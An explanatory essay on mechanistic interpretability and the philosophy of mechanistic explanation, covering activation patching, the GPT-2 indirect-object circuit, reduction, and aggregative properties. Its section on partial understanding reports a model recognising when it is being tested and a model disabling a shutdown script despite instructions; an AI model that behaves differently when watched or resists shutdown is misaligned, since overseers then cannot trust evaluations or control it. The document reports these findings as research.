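# Explaining the behaviour of AI systems through their internal mechanisms, and the aggregation assumptions this requires

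## Neural networks, their components and the regularities in their behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on data through repeated small corrections. Nobody designs the resulting computation, and reading the parameters directly reveals little about it. Trained networks still behave in regular ways. For example, a language model that correctly completes one sentence of a certain form will usually complete thousands of similar sentences correctly. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain such regularities in terms of the network's parts, what those parts do and how they fit together.

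Explanations of a network's behaviour through its components nearly always involve aggregation. They add up or average many items into one quantity, such as the effects of parts, the results on many sentences, or sometimes the results of many training runs. Whether the explanation holds depends partly on whether that step was sound. The regularity being explained also needs to be described carefully. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosophy of science the point that a search for mechanisms typically begins by characterising the phenomenon to be explained.

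### From text to scores for the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in order. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model assigns a high logit to "Mary".

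A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The components of each layer read from this vector, compute something and add the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, uses a matrix to select some of the content of the streams there, and adds the weighted average of that content to the current position's stream. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The weights depend on how well a query, computed at the current position, matches the key computed at each position the head might attend to. What the head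 copies depends on separate matrices. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other model, has 12 layers of 12 heads. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

The other main component of each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a non-linear function to it, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream.

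Since every component only adds, the logits split into one contribution per component:

logits = (token vector + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs) × final matrix

GPT-2 also rescales the sum just before the final matrix, by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so analysts who want to split the total into terms hold that factor fixed. A larger difficulty is that the terms depend on one another, since what a head in layer 9 adds depends on what earlier heads have added. The formula splits the total exactly for a single run of the network, but it does not predict how the total would change if someone removed one term.

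### Intervening on components

To find out what a component contributes to a model's behaviour, researchers change the component and measure the effect on the model's output. Ablation removes the component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on that output having its usual size, so this can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts, which removes whatever varies across those texts and keeps whatever is constant.

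Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs: a clean run on the original prompt (the text given to the model), a corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information, and a run in which one component takes its value from the other prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show that the direction of the swap matters. If an output needs only one of two components, A or B, corrupting A alone in a clean run changes nothing, because B suffices, while restoring A alone in a corrupt run brings the behaviour back. If the output needs both, the results reverse. Corrupting a component therefore tests whether it is necessary, restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and neither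 result implies the other. The choice of altered prompt also matters, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a competing one. Its exponential gives the odds of the right answer against the other, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

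With these tools researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one task. To test a circuit they ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the network's performance that survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

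where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the network with all its components ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. It does not mean that the network needs the circuit. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, components elsewhere may compensate when someone removes it.

### What a regularity is

A regularity is a stable pattern in what a network does. A full description of one specifies a set of inputs, a measure of the behaviour, a threshold or shape that the measure must meet, and a range of models. Some regularities are much broader than others.

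| Regularity | Inputs | Measure | Threshold or shape | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Two-name sentences from 15 templates | Whether "Mary" outscores "John" | At least 99% of sentences | GPT-2 small |
| Refusal | Harmful requests of many kinds | Whether a refusal phrase appears in the first 12 tokens | More than half of requests | Several chat models |
| Scaling law | A broad sample of text | Average prediction error | Smooth fall, close to a power law, as size grows | A family of models of different sizes |

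The narrow case in the first row comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the one about the store. The correct completion is the indirect object (the person who receives the drink), not the subject (the person who gives it). Refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) are general dispositions, which appear across requests that share neither wording nor topic. A scaling law is broader still because it describes how error changes from one network to the next, so it cannot be found by ablating heads in one model.

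Each parameter, such as the set of inputs, affects what an explanation has to cover. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. A regularity stated for all two-name sentences is therefore weaker, and an explanation of it must also cover these failures.

The measure matters at least as much. On the original sentences, the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but its average probability was only 49 per cent, with most of the remainder on tokens that were neither name. Explaining the first figure requires showing how the network chooses between the two names, while explaining the second also requires showing why it predicts a name at all, instead of "the" or "his". The logit difference does not help with this further question, because anything that raises both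 names' logits equally cancels out. Under greedy decoding, the right name must outscore every other token. By that standard, Mueller and colleagues measured 92 per cent for GPT-2 small and 71 per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, a model about seventy times its size. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives 79.7 per cent for GPT-2 small. The prompts also vary between these papers, so the measure cannot account for the whole spread, but the statement "GPT-2 small can do this task" is clearly still too imprecise to explain.

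The choice of measure also affects which parts look important. In experiments on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) attributed more of the effect to the last token of the subject when measuring probability than when measuring the logit difference. For dispositions, the measure can even be a quantity inside the network. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which looks for circuits behind refusal and sycophancy, measures in some experiments how strongly the network's activations point along a chosen internal direction. A circuit that explains this quantity also explains refusals only if the direction controls whether the model refuses.

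Whether models share a regularity depends on the threshold used to define it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied five chat models that refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests. All five meet a threshold of 50 per cent, but at least one fails to meet a threshold of 90 per cent, in which case the difference between the models also needs explaining.

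Widening the range of models changes the explanation most, because it can no longer refer to particular heads. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from a prompt with a different answer, make the network switch to that answer on more than 90 per cent of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, needed two each, although all six were 98.9 to 99.8 per cent accurate. Among ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, all at least 91 per cent accurate, one head was enough in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three, while the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. An explanation of why all these networks name the right person therefore cannot cite head 9.6 of GPT-2 small. It has to cite something the networks share, perhaps an algorithm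 that different heads carry out or a fact about the training text.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues identified the individual heads only for GPT-2 small. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and the algorithm they proposed for it has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Much of the later work started from this circuit, and a great deal of that work corrects it.

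| Head type | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
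| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

The previous token heads copy information about the first "John" one position to the right, onto "went". At the second "John", the induction heads use this information to attend to "went", the token that followed the first "John". The duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction and duplicate token heads both write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where.

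The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this to the final position and alter the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the identity of the name. They coded each signal as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, with 0 for an unrelated name. They found that the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, so position had more than twice the effect of identity. The mean error of this approximation was 7 per cent of the normal logit difference.

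Name movers attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to. To check this copying, Wang and colleagues passed names through the relevant matrices of each head. For the name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues guessed was a hedge against confident mistakes. Later researchers reclassified one of the two, head 10.7. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists it as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of a word from the text when earlier layers already predict it. The backup name movers contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, and then make up for most of the loss.

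With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full logit difference of 3.56. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later measured just under 90 per cent on their own sample. The figure is less decisive than it looks, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came about as close to the full network. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs untouched throughout, though the network fails the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Their reference texts for mean ablation kept the grammar and changed only the names, so the ablated heads could still signal that a name was due, and the circuit explains only the choice between the names.

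The roles of the individual heads have held up fairly well. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reran part of the analysis in *MURANO*, a software framework for such experiments, and found the same three name movers and the same two negative name movers at the extremes. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference through two of the three name movers, as expected, but slightly raised it through the third, head 9.6.

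Wang and colleagues took several steps to get from these heads to the pattern the heads are meant to explain. They averaged over sentences, summarised two signals by a sum, put eight rather different heads under one label, and studied one network out of the many that similar training could have produced. What must one assume about how parts combine, and about what an average or a group preserves, to explain such a pattern by such parts?

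## What it takes to explain a regularity by a mechanism

Philosophers of science have long debated how patterns relate to their underlying parts. On an older view, explaining a higher-level law means deriving it from lower-level laws. Most interpretability researchers work with a newer view, on which explaining a behaviour means describing the organised parts that produce it.

### Deriving one law from another

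In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel treated reduction as a kind of deduction. On his account, a higher-level law reduces to a lower-level science if it follows from that science's laws together with bridge principles, which link terms that occur only at the higher level to terms at the lower one. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), gives the example of a law known to cooks, that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. This law follows from chemistry if we identify baking soda with NaHCO3, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

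The textbook case is the gas law. For a gas of N molecules, mechanics gives

pressure × volume = ⅔ × N × mean kinetic energy of a molecule

while the gas law, with k a constant, is

pressure × volume = N × k × temperature

Mechanics has no term for temperature, so deriving the gas law from it requires the bridge principle that the mean kinetic energy of the molecules equals 3/2 × k × temperature. This principle is also an aggregation, since it replaces the speeds of many molecules with one average.

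Fodor (1974) objected that most sciences have no such bridges. If a law states that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2, reducing it to physics requires physical kinds P1 and P2 that match S1 and S2 respectively, and a physical law that P1 events bring about P2 events. Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. People pay with coins, banknotes, cheques and strings of shells, and these transactions have no interesting physical property in common. A bridge principle would have to match "monetary exchange" with an endless list of physically unrelated events, and Fodor denied that such a list could figure in a law of physics. Philosophers call it multiple realisability when many different lower-level arrangements can realise one higher-level kind.

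The same thing happens on a small scale in neural networks. When He and colleagues compared training runs of one design, the networks named the indirect object equally well but relied on different attention heads, so no single bridge principle connects "the part that names the indirect object" to a particular head in all of them.

One reply is that reduction can be local. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim argued that a higher-level kind may reduce to one thing in one sort of system and to something else in another. Temperature is mean kinetic energy in a gas, but it cannot be that in a vacuum containing only radiation. Similarly, head 9.6 can help explain what GPT-2 small does even if it explains nothing about another network. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, defended lower-level explanation more generally. Lower-level accounts give more detail while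 higher-level accounts cover more cases, and Sober saw no objective reason always to prefer wider coverage.

Reduction can also be approximate. Real gases obey the gas law only roughly, so an exact derivation of it for real gases would prove something false. Kenneth Schaffner and others therefore aimed instead to derive a corrected law close to the original. An explanation of a network's behaviour can likewise be good even if it misses some cases, provided someone measures how many it misses.

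Both replies work for questions about one system, but explaining ten networks separately by local reduction does not yet explain why all ten behave alike.

### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, starts from the observation that biologists rarely derive laws. It describes explanation in biology as the search for entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) added that a good explanation describes all the components relevant to the phenomenon and no others.

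*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the running example of a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. Touch neurons turn the tap into an electrical signal, which passes through other neurons to the muscles. Craver and colleagues stress that the worm as such has no mechanism, and that there are only mechanisms for particular things it does. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 small as such has no mechanism, but it may have one for choosing between two names.

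Craver's mutual manipulability test is meant to settle which parts belong to a mechanism. Let S be the whole system and ψ its behaviour, and let X be a candidate part and φ what X does. Then X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

1. X is part of S;
2. in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing;
3. in those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

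The changes must be what the philosopher James Woodward calls ideal interventions, which chiefly means that an intervention on one thing may affect the other only through the first. If intervening on either one leaves the other unchanged, X is irrelevant. If only one of the interventions has an effect, the test is inconclusive. Craver used the test to exclude blood flow from the mechanisms of thought. Blood flow in the brain rises while people perform mental tasks, but preventing the rise does not stop them.

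In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter argued that nothing can meet condition 3. Their example was the *Mimosa* plant, whose leaves fold when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, the tissue collapses and the leaf folds. Since the folding consists of these events, it cannot change unless at least one of them does. A touch therefore changes part and whole at once. It cannot affect the potassium through the folding, because wholes do not cause their own parts, so it must do so by a separate route, which the definition of an ideal intervention forbids. The same argument applies to every mechanism, so if the test is necessary as well as sufficient, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read it, no part is ever relevant to anything. They proposed using this defect as evidence. If manipulating the part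 changes the whole and vice versa, and interventions on the whole are "fat-handed", meaning that they also change some part, then the best available explanation is that the part helps to make up the whole.

Craver and colleagues replied that experimenters do not intervene on wholes in the first place. Someone who taps a worm changes an input, then watches both the neuron and the eventual movement. If the behaviour is a process that leads from an input to an output, the supposed top-down experiment is an ordinary causal experiment on an early stage of it. They replaced the old test with four conditions that are jointly sufficient for relevance, and they took relevance itself to consist in lying causally between input and output. The conditions carry over to language models quite directly:

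| Condition | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| With the input present, blocking the part alters or prevents the output | Silence a touch neuron, then tap the head | Ablate a head, then run the prompt |
| Stimulating the part brings about the output | Drive the neuron with a current | Patch in the head's output from another prompt |
| The part is active when the input leads to the output | Record the neuron during a tap | Record the head on the prompt |
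| The activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments | Use firing patterns that taps produce | Use activations that real text produces |

The matching condition in the last row is easy to neglect. Suppose that a tap makes a neuron fire in bursts, and an experimenter then drives it at a steady 80 pulses per second and sees the worm turn. The two experiments involve different patterns of activity, so their results can't be combined as evidence about a single pattern. Violent overstimulation can even kill a neuron, which a tap with a hair will not do. Zero ablation carries a similar risk in networks. So does steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, if the vector is much larger than any that ordinary text produces. Patching in activations from a real prompt is safer, but the resulting combination of activations may still be one that no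 prompt would produce.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, objected that Craver and colleagues had turned the relation between part and whole into ordinary causation. The phenomenon is now the relation between input and output, and rewiring the worm's brain would change that relation, but tapping the worm does not. Baumgartner and Casini also pointed out that the new conditions are only sufficient, so a part that fails them may still belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues accept this and give the example of a person's two kidneys. Each can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma by itself, so removing one has no visible effect, although both are parts of the mechanism.

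The complaint about causation matters little for networks, because interpretability researchers are looking for the causal steps from prompt to output. The lack of a test for irrelevance is more serious. The claim that 26 heads of GPT-2 small form a circuit implies that the other 118 matter little, and the experiments that identify components cannot establish that. The backup name movers resemble the spare kidney. When they can take over for a name mover, ablating it understates its part in the normal computation.

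### Naming an effect and explaining it

A regularity, however reliable, doesn't explain anything just because it has a name. Cummins made this point about psychology in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), noting that most of what one might call laws in that field are called effects. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaking mouth hear a consonant like the one the mouth appears to make. It would be odd to explain why someone heard that consonant by citing the McGurk effect, since the effect is just the fact that people hear such consonants. Cummins compared this to the doctors in Molière who attribute the effect of opium to its "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

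Being able to predict a regularity does not explain it. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the tables. Scaling laws and sycophancy are also regularities that need explaining. Saying that a model praised a bad poem because it is sycophantic places the incident in a pattern, which may be useful, but the pattern still needs explaining.

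Cummins also distinguished capacities from incidental effects. Two machines might both have the capacity to multiply, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. The second takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N. This delay is an incidental effect, useful mainly because it reveals which method the machine uses. GPT-2 small also has an incidental effect. It makes many more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats the indirect object's name, which one would expect if it works by discarding names that occur twice, but not if it used a method based on grammar.

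### From information that is present to a mechanism

Researchers who look inside a network usually begin by finding information there, but they need several more steps to establish a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out these steps in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, partly by analogy with neuroscience. They add that the result at every step depends on how one measures, and that choosing to look at neurons, heads or larger patterns is itself a hypothesis.

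Explanations most often stop too early when researchers infer that a network uses whatever information it contains. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, may recover a grammatical property of a sentence almost perfectly even if the network does not rely on that property. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to remove or alter it and find the expected change downstream.

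A change in behaviour after an intervention on a component shows that the component matters, but not what it does. When neuroscientists briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so its immediate effect overstated the region's contribution. In language models, ablation understates a component's contribution when later components make up for the loss. To identify a component's role, one has to say what operation it performs and predict which quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

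The explanation must also describe how the parts are organised. In mice waiting to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area carry a signal that predicts the movement. Either half might sustain the signal by itself, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. After they silenced both, the activity did not return to that pattern before the wait ended. So each half can maintain the signal and restore it in the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by studying either half alone.

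The last step is to find out what stays the same across conditions and implementations. In some language models, the algorithm has remained fairly stable during training and across model sizes, while the components that carry it out changed. An explanation that describes the algorithm would then generalise further than one that describes individual attention heads.

The work of Wang and colleagues on indirect object identification meets much of this standard. They used patching to show that the model uses the heads they identified, established roles by checking what the name mover heads copy, and showed how the heads are organised by tracing effects from one group to the next. They did not test whether the explanation holds across training runs, and the later comparisons suggest that a list of heads would fail that test.

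### The case for explaining behaviour by mechanisms

The general case for explaining AI behaviour in this way rests on five premises:

1. The behaviour is regular enough to have a general explanation.
2. The network's internal computation produces it.
3. The computation divides into parts whose roles someone can state.
4. A description of those parts and their organisation, much shorter than the weights, still accounts for the regularity.
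5. Researchers can find this description and check it by intervention.

We can observe whether a behaviour is regular, and many behaviours clearly are regular enough. The internal computation produces the behaviour by construction, because the weights and the prompt together fix every logit, so in a sense a complete account of any network already exists. *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) argues that an explanation must also show what the behaviour depends on, and that it is not enough for these dependences to follow in principle from something already written down. Richard Feynman, for example, said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. Similarly, a network's behaviour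 follows from its weights and the prompt, but a file of weights does not show what that behaviour depends on.

Williams and colleagues point out that the argument does not need a uniquely correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the true level, and different divisions of a network may suit different purposes.

Critics attack the short description most directly. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, compare networks to the weather and to living things, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, one could presumably replace the model with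 something far simpler. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long before. Compression also tends to discard rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Their argument counts strongly against the possibility of a short description of a whole model, but the premise concerns one regularity at a time. A model may combine a vast number of simple routines and have no short description overall. A description can also be short because it leaves out content. "The model looks up the stored fact about the person named" may be a correct account of how a model answers a certain type of question, even though a list of the facts would be very long.

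Indirect object identification is a useful test because a short description of it exists, the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed. This description is far shorter than a list of GPT-2 small's roughly 124 million parameters. But the high faithfulness score was measured on a circuit much larger than the description. Its 26 heads contain about five million parameters, and the MLPs, which the researchers left in place, contain another 57 million or so. The score therefore supports the claim that these components suffice for most of the behaviour, but it supports the three-step description only indirectly. Testing the description directly requires causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simple causal model under matching interventions.

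There is also evidence for the worry about rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Narrow regularities can therefore have short descriptions, but these have exceptions, which researchers need to count. For a disposition such as refusal, where one failure in ten thousand may matter, a description that covers 99 per cent of cases could miss all the failures.

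Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach, representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. In support, they note that removing whole layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact. Williams and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of reductionism that accompanies this proposal: a mechanism can have large parts, and searching for mechanisms does not require choosing the smallest ones. A pattern of activity is a candidate component by the criteria of Craver and colleagues if strengthening it has a predictable effect on behaviour. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which parts to choose.

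### Partial understanding

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, whose members had worked on the problem for years, announced that it had turned from completely reverse-engineering networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several reasons why even a nearly complete account seems far off. Networks store more features than they have neurons, so features overlap. Self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Models also now act over many steps, calling tools and sampling their own text, which makes their algorithms even more complicated.

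The team wants researchers to judge their progress by practical tasks, and its main example shows how much they can do with partial understanding. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in existing alignment tests, but it turned out to be good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

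This is a thin explanation. The intervention shows that something along that direction affects the model's behaviour, but not how the model recognises a test or how that recognition alters its choices. Saying only that the model behaved well because of its evaluation-awareness direction comes close to saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint, that work judged by its effect on a metric will survive whether or not it produces understanding.

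The best answer to this is that a practical task can test understanding. The team counts any falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about a model as a suitable task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports a case in which such a prediction was enough to confirm a hypothesis without examining the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems and had been warned that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This does explain something, since it shows what the behaviour depends on. The team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does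 not rule out its success. Its change of course is evidence that short descriptions are hard to find, but much weaker evidence that they don't exist.

### Explaining behaviour by training

Another strategy explains a model's behaviour by the task it was trained to do, without examining its internals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn to predict the next token of text, mostly from the internet, they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood does not affect which answer is right. One of their tests was a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

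Later tests have mostly supported this. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) let GPT-4 write out its reasoning on the same kind of cipher, and its accuracy still varied from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare versions of the tasks, but it was still more accurate on probable answers and used fewer tokens to reach them. These models are now old, and the original objective should explain less as rewards for correct solutions make up more of training.

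Unlike a list of heads, explanations of this kind apply to every network that had similar training, however its components divide the work. This makes them natural candidates for explaining why many networks share a regularity. They are also quite good at predicting failures that nobody had thought to look for.

However, many different computations can satisfy the same objective, so one cannot infer from the objective which of them a given network performs. For example, Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how many steps along the alphabet the decoding required. This suggests a noisy step-by-step process, which one could not have inferred from the goal of predicting text. Knowing the objective also doesn't show what to change inside a trained model to correct a fault. Training is the first place to look for why language models in general have trouble with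 improbable answers, but explaining how a particular model decodes a cipher, or predicting what would happen if a part of it failed, requires knowing its mechanism.

### When lower-level detail can be dropped

All these explanations leave things out. Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance gives a criterion for when this is harmless. Let E be the thing to explain, X a set of higher-level variables and Y a much larger set of lower-level ones. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if:

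- interventions on X make a difference to E;
- interventions on Y also make a difference to E;
- once X has a fixed value, further changes to Y that are compatible with this value make no difference to E.

Woodward's simplest example is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. A target's exact shade matters to whether the pigeon pecks because it determines whether the target is red. Once we know the target is red, it does not matter whether it is scarlet or crimson. Explaining the pecking by the target being red is therefore no worse than explaining it by the exact shade, even for someone who could give both explanations.

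Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realisability, which requires only that some different lower-level states share a higher-level value. Conditional irrelevance also requires that none of the differences among those states affect E. Complete irrelevance is uncommon, and Woodward allows for weaker versions. A few exceptional lower-level states may matter, as with gases, where nearly all arrangements of molecules with the same temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same large-scale behaviour. Or irrelevance may hold only within the conditions one is likely to meet. In some systems, no manageable set of higher-level variables makes the lower-level differences irrelevant even in these weaker senses, so no short explanation in terms of such variables is available.

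For the indirect object circuit, the obvious candidates for X are the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send, one about position and one about identity. A simple sum of the two predicted the logit difference closely, so the remaining detail in those heads' outputs seems nearly irrelevant. This evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues tried only a few settings of the signals, while the definition covers every change that leaves them unchanged.

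Irrelevance also depends on what one wants to explain. Which heads a network uses hardly matters if E is accuracy on the task, since networks with different key heads were about equally accurate, but it matters a great deal if E is what happens after someone ablates head 9.6. An explanation that is good enough to predict a model's ordinary behaviour may therefore be too coarse to predict how it responds to damage, further training or a deliberate attack.

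Rearranging a system's parts sometimes leaves a property of the whole unchanged. The philosopher William Wimsatt called such properties aggregative. For these properties, one can safely add up the parts without considering how they fit together.

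## Aggregative properties and the choice of parts

Whether one can safely add up the parts of a system depends on the kind of system. The ecologist Richard Levins distinguished three kinds in 1970, and Wimsatt's *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) built a general account of parts and wholes on this distinction.

In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as the average height of a crowd. People in the crowd may push and talk to one another, but this doesn't change the average. In a composed system, such as an electrical circuit, the wiring matters too. An engineer can still learn everything about each part by testing it alone, because the parts change only the signal that passes through them, not how other parts respond. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the parts are.

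A trained network fits each description in some respect. On a single run, its logits are a sum of one contribution per component, so it is an aggregate system with respect to that sum. It is also a composed system, because each head's matrices stay fixed after training. Researchers can take head 9.6 out of GPT-2 small, give it any input vectors and compute its exact output, which doesn't depend on the rest of the network. Engineers designed the division into heads, but training produced the groups of heads that identify the indirect object, and researchers had to work out which heads belonged to which group.

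Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare AI models to living organisms for a similar reason, since the mechanisms in both emerge without anyone programming them. A forum essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, starts from the stronger claim that training acts on circuits much as natural selection acts on organisms. CarolusRenniusVitellius had treated how to delineate circuits as a detail to settle later, but came to think it was the main problem. In terms of its functional parts, a network is therefore most like an evolved system.

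### Four conditions

Wimsatt's conditions make the idea of "adding up" precise. Let P be a property of a system S with parts s₁, …, sₘ, and suppose that some function F gives P in terms of the properties of the parts:

P(S) = F(properties of s₁, …, properties of sₘ)

P is aggregative with respect to this division into parts if it meets four conditions:

1. **Intersubstitution.** P stays the same if someone rearranges the parts, or exchanges any number of them for equivalent parts.
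2. **Qualitative similarity.** If someone adds or removes parts, P stays the same or, if it is a quantity, changes only in value.
3. **Decomposition and reaggregation.** P stays the same if someone takes the system apart and puts the parts together again.
4. **Linearity.** The parts do not cooperate with or inhibit one another in any way that affects P.

Intersubstitution corresponds to the commutative law of arithmetic and reaggregation to the associative law. Wimsatt allows that the conditions may overlap. A property is aggregative without qualification only if it meets all four conditions under every physically possible division into parts, which is an extremely strong demand.

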